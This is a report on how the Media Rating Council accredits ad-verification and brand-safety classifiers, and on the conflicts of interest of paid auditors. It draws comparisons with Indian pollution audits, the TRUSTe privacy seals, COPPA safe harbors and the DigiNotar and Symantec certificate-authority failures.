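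However, YouTube's accreditation excludes live streams and embedded videos, according to the Media Rating Council's *Digital Platforms Accreditation Status* (2026). Live streams are probably the hardest content to classify, because the video doesn't exist until people are already watching it, and a live stream of a massacre led advertisers to set up GARM. Embedded videos play on other sites, such as a newspaper's, so the exclusion also leaves out some of the places where news readers would see YouTube ads.

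Google claims more for the accreditation in its announcements than the MRC does. When YouTube first received it, Google said that it "confirms the effectiveness" of YouTube's brand safety systems. In June 2026, Google's *YouTube earns industry's first MRC accreditation for short-form video* described YouTube's latest accreditation, its sixth in a row, as validating the platform's protections. A Google help page is a better guide for buyers because it is closer to the MRC's wording. It says that in-stream ads and the error rate adhere to industry standards for "processes and controls".

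In April, the MRC continued to accredit DoubleVerify's property-level ad verification on desktop and mobile browsers, in apps and on connected televisions, along with segments that advertisers use to decide whether to bid. It also added five languages, including Hebrew and Telugu, for whole domains and apps, and French for connected television. These accreditations do not assure a buyer that DoubleVerify correctly judges the images or video on a page.

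In June the MRC continued to accredit IAS's systems for counting ads, measuring whether they were visible and detecting invalid traffic, "excluding Ad verification", but gave no reason for the exclusion. The July chart includes IAS's classification of YouTube content in English and Spanish, but it also includes products still in the process, and none of the three quarterly lists records a decision to accredit this one. It seems likely that IAS had applied and that the MRC had not yet voted. An advertiser who knows only that IAS "has MRC accreditation" could reasonably but wrongly assume that it covers brand safety.

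The lists record neither a grant nor a withdrawal of accreditation for Meta. The chart divides Facebook and Instagram into more than two dozen placements, such as the feed, Reels and Marketplace, so a buyer would have to look up each one and read Meta's letter. DoubleVerify and IAS have accreditations for ads on the two platforms, but these cover whether ads appeared and were visible, not what they appeared beside.

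TikTok left the Media Rating Council (MRC) process in December 2025 because of a "lack of intent to engage in third-party audit", according to the MRC's fourth-quarter list (Media Rating Council, 2026). Four months later, the MRC accredited DoubleVerify's measurement of video ads in TikTok's app. Advertisers can now get an audited count of their ads on TikTok, but the MRC's process still does not cover the content around those ads.

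The MRC gave the same reason when IAS withdrew two products from the process in January 2026, according to its first-quarter list (Media Rating Council, 2026). The products measured in-game ads and attention to ads, so their withdrawal does not affect content classification. The MRC's wording also may not mean that a withdrawal is permanent. After recording a similar lack of intent by VideoAmp, an audience measurement company, the MRC clarified that VideoAmp would reconsider in 2027, according to Daily Research News Online's *VideoAmp Withdrawn from Accreditation, MRC Confirms* (2026).

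The largest gap is that none of these quarterly lists shows content-level accreditation, new or continued, for a service that rates articles on the open web. Both content-level services on the lists rate YouTube videos. For the newspaper that loses bids on its report of a bombing, the best available assurance is property-level, which explicitly excludes the photographs and the clip at the top of the page.

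### Complaints about scope

After Adalytics raised questions about Google's skippable video ads, some of which ran outside YouTube, the MRC had to explain what its accreditation of "YouTube Brand Safety" covered. In a reply published in Adalytics' *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council*, the MRC said the accreditation was limited to YouTube and excluded live streams and the masthead, among other things. It had never stated that ads on Google's partner sites were not covered, because it thought the name implied this. It said that "in hindsight" it would provide more detailed public disclosures.

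The Media Rating Council now publishes the accreditation letters for all accredited services, and its quarterly lists specify formats, devices and exclusions. They are still hard to read for anyone who doesn't know that "3PX" means third-party exchanges, and a media buyer is more likely to see the vendor's press release. Zefr, for example, announced that its two accreditations together reinforced its role in independent reporting "across both how ads are viewed and classified on YouTube". That is true of the formats in the letter but not of Shorts, and a reader would need to see the exclusions to know this.

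The senators who wrote to TAG in February 2025 about ads on imgbb.com were also interested in the MRC. A letter on Senator Blackburn's U.S. Senate website cites the MRC's list of accredited digital services and its 2018 supplement alongside Adalytics's report. This raises the question of how a site that had hosted child sexual abuse material could carry ads when the industry had an accreditation scheme and a standard for brand safety.

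The scope of an accreditation is only a partial defence. An accreditation for counting impressions or catching bots provides no evidence about a vendor's content ratings, but even a property-level service should have rejected the site because of its reputation.

The MRC does not appear to have answered the senators in public. In its October 2025 policy, issued eight months after their letter, it acknowledged "confusion in the marketplace" about what property-level accreditation means but did not mention the letter. PPC Land reports criticism that the MRC took years to move from clarifying its guidance to enforcing it. The criticism seems fair, since the MRC had already drawn the distinction in the 2018 supplement and could see how vendors were describing their products. In the MRC's defence, it had to persuade members who buy from these vendors every day, and a stricter rule might have led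 some vendors to give up accreditation.

### Existing rules for AI, and new ones to come

The 2012 guideline and the 2018 supplement predate today's large models. In its July 2026 guidance, the Media Rating Council described how auditors already apply existing standards to AI. It worked with the accounting firms to define nine principles.

| Principle | What it asks of a model |
|---|---|
| Explainability | Someone can explain and validate its outputs |
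| Compliance | It follows the relevant MRC standards |
| Fairness | The service assesses potential bias against groups and individuals |
| Transparency | Users know enough about its purpose and design to understand its outputs |
| Security | The service protects it from unauthorised access |
| Data protection | The service uses data only as permitted and keeps it confidential |
| Reliability | Its outputs are valid and accurate by its stated expectations |
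| Accountability | The service knows its inputs, thresholds, assumptions and limitations |
| Adaptability | It can adapt to changes in technology, content and audiences |

Most of these principles would fit almost any AI system. The guidance is useful mainly because it maps each one to existing requirements. For example, under its interpretation of the minimum standards, services must disclose error rates or confidence intervals for a model's outputs and explain how they calculated its accuracy. A customer of an accredited classifier therefore has good reason to ask for these figures.

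The mapping also shows that the 2018 supplement covers some areas weakly. On fairness, it requires vendors to evaluate, govern and monitor their models, which could include checking whether a classifier wrongly flags gay publishers more often than others. It adds nothing on security, data protection or adaptability, so the general minimum standards apply to classifiers in those areas.

The standards for detecting invalid traffic require services to protect their techniques from reverse engineering and to monitor evolving threats. Content classifiers face similar opponents, including people who mass-produce AI-written pages designed to pass verification. Extending these requirements to content classifiers would make sense, as long as services did not use the protection against reverse engineering as an excuse to withhold results from auditors.

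In the meantime, the MRC suggests that customers ask a vendor what it treats as "truth" when it develops a model, which amounts to asking who produced the reference labels and how. It also suggests asking about the training data, the measures the vendor uses to validate the model in live use, and how the model performs on them. Customers may also ask what problems the MRC or another outside body noted in the vendor's method, though the vendor could presumably decline to give details because audit reports are confidential.

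A working group is drafting new AI standards, due in phases through 2026 and early 2027. For brand safety, the group is considering how well current methods label AI-generated content, whether mixing human and generated material in training data affects a model's outputs, and how to monitor performance. It is also looking at large-scale, content-level classification of television programmes. The MRC acknowledges that several areas lack defined metrics or need minimum requirements, but it has not committed to a minimum accuracy for content classifiers.

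## Who pays the auditor and what the auditor may see

A vendor that wants MRC accreditation pays for its own audit, and only the vendor, the accounting firm and the MRC's members may read the report. An auditor may be reluctant to report problems if it depends on the vendor for income, and may miss them if it sees only part of the vendor's system.

### Why a paid auditor might be lenient

The usual argument for independence has three premises. The audited company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor wants the company to hire it again, and the people who rely on the audit can't tell a careful one from a careless one. If all three are true, an auditor gains by favouring the client and risks little.

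Companies also pay some of the agencies that rate their credit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The bias need not be deliberate. Some researchers have argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests.

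One objection is that payment by the audited company does little harm if somebody else picks the auditor and sets the fee.

Concern for its reputation restrains an auditor only if outsiders eventually discover its mistakes. A large accounting firm's name is worth more to it than any one client, and outsiders usually do discover its mistakes when a company collapses a year after a clean audit. But a newspaper that loses bids because of a wrong rating may never learn why, let alone trace the loss to a lenient audit. An auditor can even profit from a reputation for leniency if the companies that hire auditors are the ones that know about it.

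Legal liability has a similar weakness, because someone first has to detect the bad work. A shareholder lawsuit against DoubleVerify, for example, alleges that the company overbilled customers for ads shown to bots. According to PPC Land's *DoubleVerify sued for allegedly not verifying its own claims*, the complaint draws on research by Adalytics and reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, so the threat of liability depended on outside investigations.

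The objection to the premise about buyers is more persuasive. One advertiser can't judge an audit, but a committee of buyers can hire specialists, read the whole report and question the auditor. The MRC works roughly this way. How well this arrangement protects everyone else depends on who sits on the committee and what they want.

### A field experiment with pollution auditors

The best causal evidence on these incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in air and water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules already included safeguards. Auditors needed certification, which they could lose for inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

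The safeguards did not work. On average, plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on 473 plants and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for two years.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
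- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

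Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect it. For particulates, a common air pollutant, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the back-checks showed that 59% were. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

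The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules in the same year reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from more honest auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of particulate readings under the new rules fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

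About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the control plants. Most of the drop was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, where the regulator's penalties were harshest. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few control plants had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate.

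Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Readings at the plants under the new rules rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise when it began. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If auditors were not assigned at random, for example, a reputation for leniency would still win them work.

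Gujarat's regulator kept much of the design. It began requiring random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and adopted a predetermined fee, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. Both organisations have an interest in the study's success, since J-PAL is the authors' research network and 3ie helped fund the work.

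An auditor of content classifiers could use back-checks too. Suppose an auditor judges 1,000 pages that a vendor flagged, and a second team judges 200 of them again without seeing the first verdicts. The auditor finds that 20 of the 200 were wrongly flagged, and the second team finds 36. They disagree about 20 pages, and on 18 of those the auditor's verdict favoured the vendor. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in 2,000 times.

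This would work only if the auditor saved each page as it was when the classifier rated it. Content categories are also less objective than pollution readings, so the second team would disagree fairly often even with an honest auditor. The direction of the disagreements would therefore matter more than their number.

The plants in Gujarat had a stronger reason to respond to honest audits than a vendor would. The regulator could cut off their electricity, and had done so to about a tenth of them in the year before the study. A vendor with a bad audit risks losing accreditation and some customers.

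### How the MRC's arrangements compare

Under a position its board adopted in 2008, the Media Rating Council (MRC) alone selects and engages the accounting firms, which makes its system similar to the reformed one in Gujarat. Ivie (2009), in *Written Testimony of George W. Ivie*, told a House committee that audited services reimburse only the direct cost of the audits and that the MRC's other funding came from members' dues, then $12,500 a year, or half that for small companies. An accounting firm that wants more of this work therefore has to please the MRC rather than the vendor.

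The MRC's public descriptions of its process don't mention back-checks or bonuses for accuracy. If it uses neither, its members have to trust that the accounting firm did the work well, although they can question the firm about the draft report.

Cost is a more common complaint. An average audit costs between $100,000 and $200,000, and a complex one might approach $1 million, according to AdExchanger's *The TV Industry Wants Accreditation. But Does It Want The MRC?*. Scott McKinley, chief executive of the data validation company Truthset, said the expense supported rich incumbents and kept out companies too small to afford an audit. Ivie replied that the MRC tries to work with small vendors financially. Back-checks would add to the expense, so a scheme that required them and stayed open to new entrants would probably need another source of money.

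An MRC member with a vested interest in a decision may attend the review meeting but not vote. This would presumably stop a platform from voting on its own classifier, but the platform could still argue its case at the meeting. The MRC does not disclose how individual members voted.

The MRC suspended its accreditation of Nielsen's television ratings in 2021. In August 2023, a meeting on whether to accredit Nielsen ratings that included Amazon's streaming data ended without a vote when it became clear that the proposal would probably fail. Both events are hard to reconcile with one former Nielsen employee's claim to AdExchanger that the MRC was in Nielsen's "back pocket". Television companies objected to the proposal because Nielsen had not offered them a similar integration, and agencies did not want to pay more for inflated ratings. These objections were partly commercial, so the greater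 risk may be that members vote for what suits their own businesses.

MRC members have different interests in content classifiers. Advertisers mainly want to avoid unsafe pages, while media companies also lose money when a vendor wrongly flags theirs. Having both kinds of member makes the MRC more balanced than a committee of buyers alone. But a small local newspaper is less likely than a large media company to pay the dues or spare someone to read a report of up to 400 pages.

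Nielsen has also bought DoubleVerify, according to afaqs!'s *Nielsen completes acquisition of ad verification firm DoubleVerify* (2026). Many members will presumably depend on one company for both audience figures and content ratings, which could make them more reluctant to confront it.

Outsiders can help write the Media Rating Council's (MRC's) standards, but on less favourable terms than vendors. Under the *MRC Standard Setting Process Participation Policy* (2024), non-members pay $5,000 a year, while members and services already under audit pay nothing. Participants may not reveal what happened in meetings, and the policy bars journalists. The *MRC Standards Setting Participant Policy* (2026) indicates that these rules would first apply to the standards for AI in measurement. A vendor under audit can therefore help draft the rules for its own classifier for free, while a university researcher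 who studies that classifier's mistakes has to pay unless the MRC grants an exemption. The fee is small compared with the cost of an audit, but it will mostly deter people with no commercial stake in the result.

### What different kinds of access reveal

Even an independent auditor can report only on what the vendor lets them examine. Casper, Ezell and colleagues describe three kinds of access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box access covers the model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers its code, training data, documentation and internal test results. They argue that black-box access alone can give misleading results, makes it hard to examine a system's components separately and offers little help in explaining failures.

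The comparison looks somewhat different for content classifiers, partly because outsiders can sometimes read ratings that pass through a browser.

| Access | What the auditor can learn | What the auditor can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the tool | Its ratings of pages the auditor chose | Why it gave a rating, and which live pages lost bids |
| Inspecting data, logs and code | How the vendor produced each rating and when it last analysed the page | How often the ratings are wrong, unless people also label a sample |
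| Capturing ratings in a browser | Ratings in ordinary use, without the vendor's cooperation | Ratings on sites that don't load them, and advertisers' settings |

Querying is more useful for auditing a classifier than for auditing a general-purpose chatbot. A classifier gives one of a small number of answers, so an auditor with a good sample and reliable labels can estimate its error rate without seeing its code. The auditor needs the vendor's or buying platform's logs to draw that sample from live traffic. Access to the model's internals would probably add less, unless the auditor was looking for ways to fool the classifier.

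A tool's rating can come from a trained model, a fixed rule, a site-wide default or a list of exceptions. Suppose an auditor queries 1,000 violent pages and the tool rates 100 of them low risk. If the auditor finds in the logs that the tool never analysed 80 of those 100, the vendor needs a better crawler or an "unknown" rating for such pages, and retraining the model would fix at most the other 20.

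A vendor may also recognise an auditor's account and handle its queries more carefully. Ratings captured in a browser are harder to manipulate, because the vendor doesn't know which visitor is a researcher. An auditor with official access could check the vendor's ratings against captured ones.

Vendors have not always disclosed even basic information. In 2024, Digiday asked DoubleVerify and IAS whether they analysed individual pages, and whether they crawled them in real time or only occasionally. Neither company answered directly.

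### Trade secrets, evasion and appeals

Vendors have reason to keep their methods secret, because competitors could copy them and people who run low-quality sites could use the details to get past the classifier. Ivie cited the risk of copying to defend the MRC's confidentiality rules, which allow specific audit findings to become public only if the audited service, the MRC and the accounting firm all agree.

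These reasons justify keeping source code and detection rules secret, since disclosing them would help competitors and evaders, but not error rates, which reveal almost nothing about how a classifier works. Confidential inspection is also practical. Casper, Ezell and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal safeguards for it, such as letting auditors work on the company's premises. The MRC already shows detailed reports to a large membership that includes many of the publishers whose pages vendors rate.

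This gives member publishers an advantage over others. According to the Media Rating Council's *Benefits of Membership*, members can apply what they learn about a service's deficiencies to their own programming and sales. Publishers outside the MRC may not know about the deficiencies.

A publisher also needs to know how a vendor rated its articles. DoubleVerify and IAS already let some publishers load ratings with their pages, so the two companies would find it hard to argue that a rating must stay secret from the site it concerns. Seekr, which also rates content, makes every item it scores available for review and shows what it flagged and why, according to Digiday.

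The evasion argument is stronger against giving detailed reasons. If a vendor told site owners which sentence or image triggered a flag, an owner could delete it and try again until the page passed. A reasonable compromise would let verified site owners see the rating, the category and the date of the last analysis, and limit how often they could request a new analysis. The newspaper that reported the station bombing would learn that the vendor had rated its article high risk for terrorism an hour after publication, which is enough information to dispute the rating.

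Publishers have at least one formal route for such a dispute, the complaints process that TAG requires of vendors with its brand safety seal. But a publisher has to discover the rating before it can complain, and the vendor reviews its own decision, so a publisher that loses may have no further appeal.

Appeals also tend to come too late. Suppose half of an article's remaining readers visit each day. If the vendor corrects the rating after three days, seven eighths of the visits will already have happened. The correction would help the publisher more if the vendor also searched for similar articles and re-rated them.

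An auditor could use a vendor's complaint records to check, for example, whether the vendor takes longer to answer small publishers and whether it repeats mistakes it has already conceded. The share of complaints the vendor upholds would be a poor measure of its error rate, though, because publishers complain only about ratings they have seen and expect to overturn.

### Auditors without an invitation

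Researchers can avoid taking a vendor's money or signing its confidentiality agreements by investigating without its permission, but the vendor may sue them. In May 2025, DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in federal court in Maryland over a report on bots, programs that load web pages with no human viewer. The same legal arguments could also apply to a report on content ratings.

Adalytics reported that ads containing DoubleVerify's code appeared to have been shown to openly declared bots and, based on logs and invoices, that ad tech vendors appeared to have billed advertisers for those ads. DoubleVerify replied that it removes ordinary bot traffic from the bill after an ad has run, and that some advertisers may not have been using its pre-bid filter. It also alleged that at least 62 of the 115 screenshots presented as showing its customers' ads had no apparent connection to the company. MediaPost's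 *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules* reports that the MRC supported part of DoubleVerify's reply, noting that the industry standard relies on filtering after ads are served.

Adalytics asked the court to dismiss the case, calling it "a textbook effort by a large corporation" to shut down protected criticism, according to MediaPost's *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit*. On 27 April 2026, Judge Theodore Chuang let most of the case proceed, including the claims of false advertising and defamation. He dismissed a claim of interference with business relations, but DoubleVerify may revise and refile it. At this stage he had to treat DoubleVerify's allegations as true, so he did not decide whether the report was misleading.

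The reasoning should worry other uninvited auditors. Most of the disputed statements were not alleged to be literally false, according to *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (Tushnet, 2026), a law professor's summary of the ruling. DoubleVerify could still sue over the implication that its service was ineffective and that customers paid for bots as a result. Adalytics had warned readers not to draw conclusions about fault or causes, but the judge found the warning insufficient because it did not disclaim that implication.

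The judge also held against Adalytics the allegation that it sent a draft to journalists before publication but never asked DoubleVerify for comment. He found the allegations about Adalytics's state of mind sufficient, though not very compelling. He was sceptical of the argument about pre-bid filters, because DoubleVerify had not alleged that any material number of its customers went without them.

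DoubleVerify's false advertising claim survived because Adalytics sells a competing service and had written on its website that it publishes research partly to attract clients. DoubleVerify will have to prove that Adalytics had this motive for publishing the report. Selling to advertisers kept Adalytics from depending on the vendors it investigates, but it also exposed the company to this claim.

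A university or charity with nothing to sell would be harder to sue for false advertising, though it could still face a defamation claim and the cost of defending it. It could also be sued on other grounds. For example, the social network X sued a non-profit, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, for allegedly breaking X's terms of service during research. A court dismissed that case in March 2024, as the Knight Institute's *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)* (2024) records.

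Researchers who capture a vendor's ratings can reduce the risk by sending the vendor the disputed pages before publication and printing its explanation. Consulting the vendor would also improve the research, because the vendor may know about a setting or a later correction that an outsider can't see. The researchers should also state what the data don't show, such as whether the advertiser had asked the vendor to block a page.

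## Seals paid for by those who display them: website privacy and web certificates

Companies began paying outsiders to vouch for their websites in the 1990s. Privacy seals are meant to show visitors that a site handles personal information properly, and web certificates let a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. The company that wants approval pays for it, as the polluting plants did in Gujarat, and both kinds of check have failed badly. TRUSTe, the best-known seal company, suffered little for its failures, whereas certificate companies have gone out of business because of theirs.

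### How TRUSTe awarded its seal

TRUSTe started in 1997 as a Californian non-profit and became a for-profit company in 2008. Its clients had to display a seal that linked to a page on TRUSTe's site showing what the seal covered and its validity date. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015), TRUSTe tested clients' sites with scanning software and by hand, interviewed clients and collected documents. It also promised to recertify every client each year, to catch changes such as a new use of tracking cookies.

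Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, describes a less thorough process. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and charged up to $7,999 a year. It had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

The website seal was also narrow, mostly covering what a site disclosed about its use of personal data. It did not limit how many emails a site could send to registered users or restrict spyware in the software a site offered for download.

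### Whether the seal identified better sites

Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, suspected adverse selection. If a certifier checks very little, untrustworthy sites can get its seal as easily as trustworthy ones can, and may want it more. A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones.

To test this, Edelman used independent data on how sites behaved from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its software entered a new email address in each form it found and counted the messages that came back. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau.

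| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe's members were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as other sites. At the other sites' failure rate, about 23 members would have failed SiteAdvisor's tests instead of 50. The difference persisted when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

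Only three of the 287 BBBOnLine members in the sample were bad sites, a lower rate than average, which Edelman attributes to closer scrutiny of applicants. If the seal made no difference, a sample of that size would still contain three or fewer bad sites about 7% of the time, so the evidence that the seal identified better sites is weak. The scrutiny also slowed the scheme, and applications became backlogged. BBBOnLine later closed the privacy seal to new applicants, apparently because too few sites had joined.

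TRUSTe (2006) had replied to an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site had to change something before it passed. It also said that two of the four untrustworthy members Edelman had named had left, and that one had been on the list only because of a database error. It objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy, and said that TRUSTe, as an accreditation programme, would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

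The objection about SiteAdvisor is partly right. A site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules, so the study does not show that TRUSTe misapplied its own standard. But most visitors presumably took the seal as a sign of a decent site, and those who did would have done better to ignore it.

Edelman attributes the seal's survival to users learning slowly, which lets reputable early members lend their credibility to those who join later. None of the 28 members TRUSTe had in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. (This is lower than the 5.4% for members among the half million popular sites, presumably because it also includes members outside that group.) Edelman had no record of sites' past behavior and assumed it had not changed, so the trend is only suggestive.

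### The reviews that never took place

In November 2014 TRUSTe agreed to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived consumers. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe skipped the promised annual review in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and January 2013, and that it recertified clients that still described it as a non-profit years after it had become a for-profit company.

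TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle and did not admit wrongdoing. The final order, which the Federal Trade Commission (2015) approved the following March, prohibits it from misrepresenting its certification process. The payment came to less than $200 for each missed review, while a client could pay thousands of dollars a year for the seal. TRUSTe may well have saved more by skipping the reviews than it paid.

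The FTC accused TRUSTe of breaking its promises, not of setting low standards. If TRUSTe had promised a review every five years, the same conduct might have been lawful. Similarly, it would presumably be hard to accuse an advertising certifier of deception if it promised only to check a vendor's procedures and the vendor's classifier then missed most violent videos.

### Approved programmes for children's privacy

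The FTC has more control over certifiers of children's privacy. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires sites to get parents' consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Industry groups can ask the FTC to approve a "safe harbor" programme with rules at least as protective as the FTC's own. The law treats a site that follows the programme's rules as complying with the FTC's rules, a legal benefit that TRUSTe's ordinary seal lacked. In return, the programme must review every member at least once a year.

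These programmes also depend on members' fees, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was slow to discipline them. It first removed one in August 2021, two decades after the rule took effect. The FTC said it had warned Aristotle, one of seven approved programmes, that it might not be monitoring its members sufficiently. Aristotle's answer was inadequate, and FTC staff said they would recommend revoking its approval. Aristotle withdrew before the commissioners could vote. Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said there was "a clear conflict of interest" when companies fund the organisation that supervises them.

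Parents also had trouble finding out which companies belonged to a programme. Public Knowledge (2024), an advocacy group, cites the games company Miniclip, which claimed to be a member of one programme until mid-2019, although the programme had ended its membership in 2015. Certification also did not reliably identify better products. Researchers ran 5,855 children's Android apps and found that 24 of the 237 certified ones sent out location or contact details without consent, about twice the rate for the whole group. Some of the apps may have qualified for exemptions.

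The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) tightened supervision. Each programme must now publish a list of its members and the sites and services it has certified. The list must show when an app is certified for one operating system but not another. eCFR's *§ 312.11 Safe harbor programs* requires programmes to update the list every six months. They must also tell the FTC each year which members left, which they disciplined, and whether they sell members other services, such as training. From 2028 they must report every three years on the technology they use to assess members.

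The FTC rejected two stronger measures. One was a commenter's proposal that programmes publish their assessments of members. The FTC replied that assessments may contain confidential information, and that publication could discourage programmes from identifying problems that members need to fix. The other was separate rules on conflicts of interest, which the FTC decided were unnecessary given the new reports.

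The argument about discouragement has some force, because a programme paid by its members would be reluctant to embarrass them in public. But it applies more to detailed findings than to results such as a classifier's error rates.

### Why browsers require audits

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that the encrypted connection leads to the bank. For this, the bank gets a certificate, a digitally signed file that links its web address to its encryption key. A certificate authority signs the file after checking that the bank controls the address, and the browser accepts the signature if the authority is on its trusted list. Any trusted authority can normally issue a certificate for any site, so one careless authority can put every site's users at risk.

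Browser makers require certificate authorities to pass an audit every year, and the authorities hire and pay the auditors. Hundreds of companies were issuing certificates under limited supervision in 2011, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011). They could sell certificates as long as they met the browser makers' conditions.

In November 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) gave DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the government, a three-year certificate of compliance, subject to yearly surveillance audits. Eight months later, an intruder was issuing certificates on DigiNotar's servers.

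*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an investigation by the security company Fox-IT, reconstructed the intrusion. The intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network that held its certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar had an automated test that compared the certificates issued with its own records, but the test was not working. It exposed the mismatch after it was working again on 19 July. DigiNotar revoked the rogue certificates it found and believed by the end of July that it had contained the intrusion.

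However, DigiNotar had missed a certificate that was valid for all of Google's sites. Attackers used it for weeks to intercept traffic from roughly 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. On 28 August, a Gmail user there posted a warning that Google's Chrome browser had displayed. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, so it rejected the certificate, which other browsers would have accepted. Fox-IT eventually identified 531 rogue certificates and could not rule out more, because DigiNotar kept its logs on the servers that the intruder had compromised and altered.

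The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most of the browser makers that still trusted the company then did the same. A court declared it bankrupt on 20 September, just over three weeks after the Gmail user's post.

### What the auditors had missed

DigiNotar had basic security weaknesses despite its periodic audits, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The servers investigated had no antivirus software, passwords were weak and logging was poor. DigiNotar also failed to report the attack promptly to its customers or the authorities.

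Schultze (2011), in *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, asked on a Mozilla mailing list whether Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, would keep accepting PricewaterhouseCoopers' audits. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla replied that this was undecided. Another participant, Jean-Marc Desperrier, suggested that the audit criteria might allow major flaws, DigiNotar might have hidden something, or the auditors might have done a bad job. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, but browser makers could not tell which was true because they had typically received only a short formal statement.

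PricewaterhouseCoopers had warned in an earlier opinion on DigiNotar (2008) that "errors or fraud may occur and not be detected". The warning is standard and fair, but it makes it hard to hold an auditor responsible afterwards. Lucas Adamski proposed that Mozilla should stop accepting an auditor's reports for six months if an authority the auditor had passed was later compromised. A second failure would lead to a twelve-month ban and a third to a permanent one. This would give auditors a reason to look harder, though it would also punish a careful auditor whose client had lied or been unlucky.

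Schultze suggested that authorities should disclose more of the audit documents. A participant who had worked as an auditor doubted that outsiders could understand them, then mentioned an earlier failure at another authority, Comodo, where the problem had appeared in the audit report but nobody had acted on it. That failure seems a better reason to assign someone to read the reports than to keep them secret.

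### Certificates that anyone can look up

Engineers at Google responded to such failures with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Before an authority issues a certificate, it sends the details to several logs. Each log returns a signed receipt that commits its operator to publishing the entry, and the authority attaches the receipts to the certificate. Chrome has required receipts for all newly issued certificates since 2018, so an unlogged certificate is of little use for attacking Chrome users.

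The logs are hard to falsify because each log's operator regularly signs a short digital fingerprint calculated from all its entries. If the operator later changed or deleted an entry, the new fingerprint would be inconsistent with the old one, and anyone who had kept the old one could prove the tampering.

A log makes a certificate visible to the site's owner, who knows which certificates it has requested, but does not check whether the certificate is legitimate. If the system had existed in July 2011 and browsers had enforced it, Google could have found the rogue certificate within a day or so. Instead, seven weeks passed between the first rogue certificate and the Gmail user's post.

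In 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued it and said that its staff had created it for testing. Google searched the logs further and found more unauthorised certificates than Symantec's own review had. Symantec's annual audits had missed them. In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found another batch in the logs, and the investigation that followed found that Symantec had allowed partner companies to approve certificates with too little supervision.

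Browser makers then withdrew their trust in stages. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in the spring of 2018 and the rest that October, which gave website owners time to replace them. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

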